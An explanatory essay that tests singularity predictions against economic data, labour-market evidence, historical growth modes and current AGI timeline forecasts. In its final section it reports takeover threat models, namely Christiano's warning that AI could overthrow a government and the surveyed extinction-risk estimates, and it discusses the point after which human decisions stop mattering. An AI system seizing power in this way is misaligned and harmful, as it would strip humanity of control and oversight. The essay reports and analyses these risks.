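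The demand-side route depends on what consumers buy. Suppose they spend half their money on information services, where productivity grows 10% a year, and half on personal care, where it never grows. Total growth is the average of the two rates, weighted by spending, so it starts at 5%. Nordhaus's formula shows how the weights then change:

growth of (information spending ÷ care spending) = (elasticity − 1) × (10% − 0%)

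| Elasticity | Growth at the start | After 20 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5% | 2.7% | 0.8% |
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.5 | 5% | 7.3% | 9.2% |

In the first row, information services improve as fast as ever, but they become so cheap that people spend almost all their money on care. The economy then grows barely faster than its slowest sector. Economists call this "Baumol's cost disease", after William Baumol. In the last row, growth approaches 10% but can't exceed it, so changes in what people buy would never raise this economy's growth to 20%.

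The supply-side route has no such ceiling. Companies produce goods with labour and information capital, such as computers and software, and can use part of their output to make more capital. If the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital is above 1, capital gradually takes over production. Better computers then produce more output, which companies use to make more computers, so the growth rate keeps rising. In Nordhaus's simulation, with a fixed number of workers, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of 1.25, growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years.

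By year 80, wages in the simulation are growing by 200% a year, even though workers receive a vanishing share of total income. Wages rise because machines never replace workers perfectly. If machines could fully replace unskilled workers, for example, those workers' wages would fall along with the price of the machines.

As in Ord's counterexample, output in this model grows faster than exponentially but remains finite at every date. The model also leaves out recursive self-improvement, because capital improves by 10% a year whatever the economy does. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which production generates data that make machines more productive. Output can become infinite by a definite date, even if labour and capital are poor substitutes at any given moment. If this model is right, weak substitution today is weaker evidence against a singularity than Nordhaus's analysis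 suggests.

### Nordhaus's seven tests

Nordhaus derived one demand-side and six supply-side tests and applied them to US data that mostly ended between 2012 and 2014.

| What an approaching singularity should cause | What Nordhaus found | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spending moves towards goods whose prices fall fastest | It moved slightly the other way, lowering consumption growth by at most 0.1 points a year | Negative |
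| Productivity grows faster and faster | Growth averaged 1.3% a year from 1949 to 2014 and did not accelerate | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | It rose by nearly 0.5 points a year after 2000 | Positive |
| Capital goods get cheaper ever faster, relative to wages | Their relative price fell 1.5% a year in the 1990s but only 0.5% a year from 2000 to 2012 | Negative |
| Capital grows much faster than output | It grew more slowly than output | Negative |
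| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Software, research and other intellectual property rose from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive |
| Wages grow faster and faster | Growth slowed from 2.0% a year in the 1990s to 1.1% from 2000 to 2013 | Negative |

By extending the two positive trends, Nordhaus estimated that the singularity was about a century away or more.

The seven tests are not equally good, so five negative results are not decisive. Nordhaus calls faster productivity growth the most important prediction but admits that it could have many other causes. The two positive results came from the tests based on shares, which he considers perhaps the most useful because errors in measuring prices barely affect them.

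Hal Varian, then Google's chief economist, argued that official statistics were missing a productivity boom because they count free online services as worth nothing. Nordhaus used the time people spent online to estimate the missing value at about $135 billion in 2015, or 0.7% of US output. Leaving it out would have lowered measured productivity growth by only about 0.04 percentage points a year.

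### The tests in 2026

Output per hour in US businesses outside farming rose 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% over the previous twelve years but no faster than its average since 1947. Nordhaus used a stricter measure of productivity that removes the effect of giving workers more equipment. Recent growth would probably look weaker on that measure because companies have been buying so much equipment.

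Growth in total output is much more erratic. *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026) puts it at an annual rate of 4.3%, up from 2.2% in the previous quarter. The first estimate was 3.4%. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports growth of 0.2% in the last quarter of 2025, so one strong quarter is poor evidence of a new trend.

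Capital's share of income is still rising. Workers received 53.0% of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947. Popular Information's *A new low for American workers* (2026) gives 63.9% for early 2000. The share not going to workers has therefore risen from 36.1% to 47.0%, or about 0.41 points a year. In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share reaches 80%. At this pace, that would happen around 2107, close to his 2015 estimate of 2100, give or take twenty years.

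The labour share fell faster over the past year. Fortune (2026) reported a labour share of 53.8% for the third quarter of 2025, and if the share kept falling by 0.8 points a year, capital's share would reach 80% in about 41 years. But the figure for the first quarter of 2026, which Hiring Lab (2026) reported as 54.1%, was later revised to 53.7%, a change half as large as that annual fall. GDN Online also points out that labour's share has been falling for decades for reasons that have little to do with AI, including weaker trade unions and globalisation.

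Investment has changed most. *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that annual US investment in AI hardware is $697 billion higher than in 2022, a difference equal to 2.1% of US output. Companies worldwide are spending more than $1 trillion on AI-related equipment and buildings in 2026. US data-centre construction reached an annual pace of $105.2 billion in October, nearly double the figure a year earlier, according to *US labor market loses 6,000 Jobs in November* (Hindustan Times, 2026).

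This boom should raise information capital's share of all capital, but by a rough calculation the share would stay far below 80%. Suppose all private capital is worth two and a half times annual output. Extra hardware worth 2.1% of output then adds about 0.8 percentage points to computing's share in a year. If the hardware lasts five years and spending stays at this level, the gain levels off at about 4 points, which would roughly double the share that information processing equipment had in 2012.

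The AI investment boom adds less to US growth than the spending suggests. Rainey (2026), in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment*, notes that imports of computer chips offset part of this boost and that data centres are squeezing out home building.

Wages still don't point to a singularity. Hourly pay rose 2.2% faster than consumer prices in 2024, 1.4% faster in 2025, and 1.0% faster in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

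Slow adoption may explain why so few of the tests have changed. A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to the Census Bureau survey that Goldman cites. That is 2.3 percentage points more than businesses had predicted six months earlier. But a business counts as a user even if AI does very little of its work. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same share as before.

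### Technological unemployment

Vinge expected mass technological unemployment near the singularity. IndustryWeek's *November Jobs Report* (2026) puts US unemployment at 4.0%, down from 4.5% a year earlier. Employers cut 6,000 jobs in November, but they had added an average of 86,000 a month from January to October, compared with 9,700 a month in 2025. The unemployment rate can understate weakness in the job market, because retirements and lower immigration have left fewer people looking for work.

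Direct counts of jobs lost to AI are small. Goldman counted 208,000 layoffs that companies blamed on AI between May 2023 and October 2026, about 5,000 a month. This count leaves out jobs that companies stopped filling. Goldman also modeled the overall effect and estimated the net loss at about 11,000 jobs a month in June, or less than 0.1% of US jobs a year.

Companies' explanations for layoffs are also unreliable. The consultancy Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 38,579 announced job cuts that companies blamed on AI in May, 1,265 in October and 20,992 in November, according to IBTimes UK's *Goldman Sachs Tracks 208,000 Announced AI Layoffs* (2026). AI did not become far less capable and then recover between May and November, so these swings must partly reflect what companies choose to announce.

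The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, surveyed more than 8,000 employers in 13 countries. Infobae's *Goldman Sachs contó 208.000 despidos en Estados Unidos* (2026) reports that 11% of the companies that use AI had reduced their staff in the past year, compared with 12% of those that don't. This is mildly reassuring, but growing companies may be more likely to adopt AI, which would hide some of the jobs it replaces.

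The effects are clearer among particular workers. Employment in US call centres is 39% below its trend, according to Goldman. Infobae's *Los despedidos de trabajos expuestos a la IA tardan un mes más* (2026) describes a Stanford study of payroll records, which found that employment among people aged 22 to 25 was about 19% lower in the jobs most exposed to AI than in less exposed ones. Companies had mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they already employed. The Stanford researchers saw no widespread displacement, and Yale's Budget Lab found no link between exposure to AI and changes in employment.

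The evidence therefore fits an early stage of Vinge's prediction at best. Goldman expects AI to displace one worker in 11 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI could displace one in 11 workers, Goldman says*), but thinks most layoffs will come in a recession, which is when companies have usually cut jobs after automating work. If Goldman is right, low unemployment during an investment boom is a poor measure of how many jobs AI could already do.

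### Hanson's growth modes

Nordhaus's data cover less than a century. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, used estimates of world output going back two million years in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (2000). He found that they fit three periods of exponential growth, based on hunting, farming and industry. In each period, world output increased a few hundred times and grew about a hundred times faster than in the one before.

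In his earlier post *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998), Hanson put the doubling time of the industrial economy at 15 years. A mode a hundred times faster would double output about every 55 days. In his 2000 paper, he wrote that the pattern "weakly suggests" that such a mode could begin within a century. The evidence is weak because the pattern includes only two transitions and does not explain what would cause a third. But it shows why decades of steady growth are poor evidence that growth will stay steady, since farming economies also grew steadily for a long time before industry overtook them.

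The old data are a serious weakness. For most of the period, Hanson had to rely on population estimates. Garfinkel examined such estimates in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* and found most of them extremely unreliable. For 10,000 BC to 400 BC, a well-known series by the economist Michael Kremer appears to rest on a single speculative paragraph in an older book.

Garfinkel was mainly criticising a different theory, that growth has accelerated smoothly since people began farming. But poor population figures also undermine Hanson's estimates of how fast the early modes grew. One reply to Garfinkel accepts that getting the population in AD 1 wrong by a factor of 1.5 could remove the evidence of acceleration before 1500, but argues that the better data since 1500 still show growth speeding up. The Industrial Revolution therefore remains good evidence that growth can speed up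 dramatically, but one well-documented case can't establish how often this happens or how large the next increase would be.

### What each view expects next

Those who expect no singularity should expect growth to stay near its present rate or to slow. *Is Growth Additive?* (Jones, López-Salido and Philippon, 2026) finds that productivity tends to rise by equal amounts over time, not equal percentages. A rise from 100 to 102 in a year is 2% growth, but the same two-point rise from 200 is only 1%. A lasting rise in the percentage growth rate would count against this view.

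If people and machines advance together, productivity and pay should rise together, and companies should keep hiring inexperienced workers. In a gradual takeover, labour's share should keep falling. Today's record-low labour share and slowly rising pay resemble what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, though the older causes of the decline could also explain both. Nordhaus adds that people would still receive capital's income as long as they owned the companies. Labour's share therefore measures how much the economy depends on workers, but control of the economy also depends on who owns it and whether they can still direct it.

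A rapid change inside AI laboratories might not show up in any of these figures. National accounts generally value companies' in-house research by what it costs. Until someone uses a breakthrough to produce something, it therefore looks the same as a failed project with the same budget.

Even production that AI runs entirely by itself could go unnoticed for years. If it made up 0.1% of the economy and doubled every year, it would add about 0.1 percentage points to growth in the first year and 0.8 in the fourth. That is still less than the 0.9-point revision to growth in the third quarter of 2026. In the seventh year it would add about 6 points, which would be obvious. Nordhaus expected plenty of warning because his simulated singularity took decades to build up, with capital improving by a steady 10% a year. If AI improved much faster than that, his tests might turn positive only a few years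 before growth passed 20%.

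## How well the singularity has been dated

Nordhaus's date for an economic singularity, around 2100, is one of the latest on record. Good's date for an ultraintelligent machine, one of the earliest, passed a quarter of a century ago. The table lists the best-known early forecasts and the event each author predicted. Turing's forecast is taken from *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012).

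| Author | Forecast made | Event | Date | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing | 1950 | Machines fool 30% of judges in conversation | By 2000 | Missed |
| Good | 1965 | An ultraintelligent machine | More likely than not before 2001 | Did not happen |
| Vinge | 1993 and 2010 | Greater-than-human intelligence | Between 2005 and 2030 | Not before 2005; 2030 still open |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | Human-level AI that passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Open |
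| Kurzweil | 2005 | A singularity in which people merge with machine intelligence | 2045 | Open |

Only Turing's and Good's forecasts have passed their end dates. Good's is hard to penalize because he said only "more likely than not", which could mean a probability as low as 51%. When an event doesn't happen, a 51% forecast scores barely worse than a 50% one.

Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and he told an AI conference in 2010 that he stood by both dates. He called it the most likely "non-catastrophic" outcome, so a nuclear war that stopped the research would not have counted against his prediction. He was right about 2005, though that was the easier date to get right. The 2030 date can be checked at the end of that year, and a fair check would use Vinge's strict definition rather than the looser ones of the executives who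 announced a singularity in 2026.

Kurzweil's earlier date is 2029, when he expects a machine to pass the Turing test. Armstrong and Sotala use this as an example of a forecast that anyone can check as it stands. That overstates how easy it is to check, because fooling a casual judge for five minutes is far easier than fooling an expert for two hours. His 2045 date will be harder to assess, since there is no agreed way to measure the billionfold growth in intelligence that he expects by then.

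### Do forecasters choose dates they will live to see?

In 2007 Kevin Kelly proposed that people tend to predict a welcome technology will arrive at the latest date when they could still be alive to enjoy it. He called this the *Maes–Garreau law*, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the author Joel Garreau. Maes had looked up people who publicly predicted that humans would upload their minds to computers, and found that each expected it around the time they would turn 70. Nobody kept her data, according to AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law*.

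Armstrong and Sotala tested the law on a collection of published forecasts of human-level AI. Of the 55 forecasts for which they could estimate the forecaster's life expectancy, only 12 (22%) gave a date within five years of the forecaster's expected death. If the dates had been spread evenly over the thirty years before and after expected death, about 17% would have fallen in that range. The law also implies that older people should expect AI sooner, because they have less time left, but AI Impacts found almost no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted time to AI.

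This is good evidence against the law for predictions of human-level AI, but not necessarily for predictions of the singularity. AI Impacts points out that people who hope to escape death have more reason to be biased about mind uploading or a singularity, either of which might save them, than about human-level AI. The best-known predictions don't settle whether the law holds for the singularity. Kurzweil, born in 1948, would be 97 in 2045, well past a normal life expectancy, though he hopes medicine will keep him alive much longer. Good lived until 2009 and saw his own date pass. A few predictions that fit the law prove little, because a middle-aged person may live to see any date in the next thirty years.

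Armstrong and Sotala also found support for the old suspicion that forecasters always place AI about twenty years away. About a third of the forecasts placed it 16 to 25 years ahead. They also reported that experts' forecasts looked just like everyone else's, but *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* (Grace, 2016) traced that finding to a misread spreadsheet. The column they had taken for expertise recorded how each forecaster arrived at a date, and several people, including Good and Kurzweil, appeared on both sides of the comparison. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. When Armstrong sorted the forecasts again, 54% of those by researchers working on AGI fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% of those by other AI researchers. Expertise therefore does affect forecasts, though it doesn't necessarily make them more accurate.

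Surveys of AI researchers show that their forecasts have moved closer. Portfolio's Hungarian article *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives the median date by which respondents thought machines had an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. That date was 45 years away in 2016 and 18 years away in December 2024. The distance shrank by 27 years while only eight passed, so researchers were responding to events and not just repeating that AI is twenty years away.

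### Dating by curve fitting

Another method is to fit a curve to past data and read off the date at which it becomes infinite. Pedersen (2026), in *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, did this half in jest and got 18 July 2034. The curve is a hyperbola:

indicator = k ÷ (date of singularity − present date) + c

The indicator becomes infinite when the two dates meet. Pedersen applied the formula to five indicators:

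- scores on MMLU, the multiple-choice exam
- the number of tokens a dollar buys
- the gaps between major model releases
- the share of code written by the assistant Copilot
- the number of papers about "emergent" AI behaviour in the previous twelve months

For each indicator, Pedersen tried many dates and looked for the one at which the curve fitted best. For four of them, the fit kept improving as the date moved further into the future, which means that a straight line fitted best. Only the count of papers had a best date. When a reader found three wrong MMLU scores, Pedersen corrected them, but the resulting date did not change at all because MMLU had no influence on it.

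The date therefore reflects how fast researchers' interest in emergence is growing. Pedersen acknowledges this, and concludes that machines are improving at a constant rate while people panic at an accelerating one. The claim about people has some support, but the claim about machines does not follow, because three of the four "linear" indicators had little chance of showing acceleration. Two of them, an exam score and a share of code, cannot exceed 100%, so they could not have curved towards infinity. For the third, tokens per dollar, Pedersen took the logarithm, which turns exponential growth into a straight line.

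More generally, a hyperbola can give a date for a singularity even when growth is only exponential. If c is zero, the time left until the singularity always equals the time the last doubling took. If something grows exponentially, doubling every two years, a hyperbola drawn through its latest doubling puts the singularity two years away. A hyperbola drawn a year later will also put it two years away. To support a date, a forecaster needs enough data to show that the doubling time is shrinking.

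Even with enough data, a comparison between curves can mislead if they are fitted by different methods. One post on the forum LessWrong fitted a hyperbola to METR's time horizons and predicted a singularity in the near future. A reply, *Hyperbolic model fits METR capabilities estimate worse than exponential*, objected that the post contained a serious error, because it had fitted the hyperbola to the time horizons themselves but the exponential to their logarithms, which put the exponential at a disadvantage. When both were fitted by the same method, the exponential had the smaller error, 0.107 against 0.141.

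An exponential never becomes infinite, so anyone who uses one to date the singularity has to choose a threshold. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) extrapolates the revenue of leading AI companies, then about $20 billion a year and growing 4.1-fold annually, until it reaches $100 trillion, roughly the output of the world economy, at the end of 2031. Doubling the starting figure would bring the date forward by only six months, but growth of 2.5-fold a year would delay it to 2035. The AI Futures Project considers it unclear what level of revenue would indicate AGI.

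The physicist Theodore Modis fits a curve that points the other way. Modis (2024), in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, uses 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the internet, that he compiled from thirteen sources. Kurzweil used the same milestones in 2005 as evidence that a singularity was coming. Modis assumes that they are all equally important and measures the complexity each one added as:

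complexity = 1 ÷ years until the next milestone

An exponential curve and a logistic one, which eventually levels off, fit the past about equally well. They disagree about when later milestones should arrive:

| Milestone | Exponential curve | Logistic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 29th | 2009 | 2033 |
| 30th | 2015 | 2078 |
| 31st | 2018 | 2146 |
| 32nd | 2020 | 2270 |
| 33rd | 2021 | 2515 |

On the exponential curve, each gap between milestones is about half as long as the one before, so infinitely many milestones would have arrived by the early 2020s. Modis is right that this didn't happen. This is evidence against extrapolating the curve, but not against Kurzweil's date of 2045, which he didn't derive from it.

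The logistic curve may also be wrong, even though the exponential failed. Modis's fit puts the halfway point of all growth in complexity at 1990, the date of the last milestone. Before its halfway point, a logistic curve looks much like an exponential, and the two fits differ noticeably only at the most recent data point. The fit also depends on what Modis counts as a milestone. He sees nothing in the past 25 years as important as nuclear energy, DNA or the internet. Someone else might include language models, and a new milestone in the 2020s would come well before his curve predicts the next one.

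### What current forecasts date

The AI Futures Project, a small research group, has revised its dates more publicly than most. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027. By December it had moved its dates later. A Japanese article, *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？* (一色, 2026), gives the group's central estimates as May 2031 for AI that could replace a company's programmers and July 2034 for superintelligence. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead changed the group's dates only slightly and felt "somewhat more confident" in them (*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026).

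Three months later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. By their definition, AI reaches this level when a company would rather have only AI researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. They changed their forecast mainly because METR's report on Anthropic implied that AI was making the company's progress about 1.7 times as fast. Even the group's most aggressive August forecast had put the chance of a speed-up that large by November at less than 4%.

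A surprise of that size means the model was wrong, the measurement was wrong, or both. Lifland and colleagues looked mainly for faults in the model. But METR would not have been surprised if Anthropic's pace were only 1.3 times its historical rate. If AI caused 80% of that smaller increase, its contribution would be a factor of about 1.2. Lifland and colleagues used the same factor for May in one of their calculations, so there would have been no jump to explain. Their methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of these methods depend on METR's estimate or on Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

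In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel about a much broader milestone, AGI. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost of human labour. Panelists estimated when most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. The median was 2050 for AI experts and 2047 for superforecasters, people with an excellent record on general forecasting questions.

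Those medians assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the panel thought 80% likely. An even chance overall therefore corresponds to a 62.5% chance on that assumption (50 ÷ 80). The panel's estimates on that assumption were 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065, which puts the date for an even chance overall at roughly 2057.

Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* separates what AI can do from what people use it for. It gives a 50% chance that by 2034 AI will be intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge jobs, and a 50% chance that AI will actually be doing half of them less than ten years after it reaches that level.

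| Forecaster | When asked | Event | Central date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 |
| Astral Codex Ten | Undated | AI could do 90% of knowledge jobs | 2034 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines do every task better and more cheaply | 2042 |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AI outperforms leading professionals in all mainly non-physical work | 2047 |
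| AI experts | April–May 2026 | The same | 2050 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | Machines can take over every occupation | 2098 |

### Why the dates are decades apart

The way an event is defined can greatly change its forecast date. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 put the automation of all occupations 56 years after the date when machines would do every task better and more cheaply, although the two events sound almost the same. Even with one definition, different ways of asking can shift the answer by 10 to 15 years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND.

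But definitions explain little of the gap between the AI Futures Project and the panel. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and that milestone is at least as demanding as the panel's. They expect a superhuman researcher to build such a system quickly, so they forecast a short gap between events that other people place decades apart. The choice of definition therefore matters less to forecasters who expect an intelligence explosion.

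The polling date explains more, because the panel answered before AI solved its first Millennium Prize problem and before METR published its report. Researchers' median date for machines that do every task moved twelve years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the largest shift so far. If the panel's medians had also moved twelve years earlier since May, they would now be 2035 and 2038, still many years after 2027. Forecasts don't always move in the same direction, though. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) shows forecasters choosing earlier dates in 2023 and 2024, mostly later ones in 2025, and earlier ones again in 2026.

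The panel's record suggests that its dates may still be too late. Its experts expected METR's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and METR published a result close to that three days before the poll closed. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored many forecasts from the previous eighteen months. Superforecasters underestimated progress the most, AI experts also underestimated it, and the heads of AI companies slightly overestimated it. In the December 2024 survey, the median researcher expected AI to solve a mathematical problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054, but it did so in less than two years. Armstrong and Sotala warned in 2012 that people can often predict the results of steady work but not when someone will have a new insight, and that mathematicians seldom try to date a major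 proof.

However, Todd's scores mostly concern benchmarks, mathematics and revenue. Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have a large effect on economic growth or employment. The panel counts AI as AGI only if it outperforms leading professionals in every listed occupation, so a single occupation in which AI lags could delay AGI for years, however quickly AI improves at mathematics.

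The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether faster AI research will keep speeding itself up. *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon advance as much in two years as it did from 2018 to 2024. AI forecasting specialists put the chance at 20%, and superforecasters put it at 8%.

People who have read the same evidence can make much closer forecasts. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, responded to METR's report a week after the AI Futures Project did. He put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but said he would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028 without a slowdown. Their apparent agreement may partly reflect shared assumptions, which are common in the small AI safety community. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community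 is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic of intelligence explosions who thinks METR's heavily redacted report "is missing too much" to be convincing. Sarma and colleagues say that even people in the same organisation who look at the same data often reach very different conclusions.

### Dates for dominance and collaboration

Nearly all these forecasts predict when a capability will arrive, but not who will be in charge at that point. Mowshowitz lists several events that people may mean by "AI timelines", including the arrival of a capability, its effects on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and a visible takeover. Forecasters have published many dates for the first and hardly any for the last two.

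In lectures published in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board who was speaking for himself, warns that AI systems could successfully overthrow a government as early as 2027. He also puts the chance of an AI takeover at about one half if people build AI as fast and as easily as they can. He gives no probability for the 2027 warning and no date for the takeover estimate, so neither would be refuted if 2027 passed without a takeover. Mother Jones reports that most people in AI safety expect such extreme risks to be a few years away, not a few months.

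The December 2024 survey also gives no year for its estimate of catastrophic risk. Its median respondent gave a 10% chance that AI would eventually cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power.

Even fewer forecasts give a date for the collaboration scenario. The researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) expected AI first to speed up their work, then to handle parts of it while people set the direction, and finally to run whole research projects alone, but they disagreed widely about when this would happen. If they are right about the order, collaboration is a temporary stage, and it would be useful to forecast when it will end.

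The AI Futures Project defines its superhuman researcher by comparing AI working alone with people working alone, so the date it forecasts may not be the date collaboration ends. A company could prefer the AI to people and still get better results by using both. To date the end of collaboration, a forecaster would have to name the year when adding the best people to the best AI no longer improves the research. Licklider's guess that symbiosis would last 10 to 500 years is one of the few attempts, and that range fits almost any date in the table.
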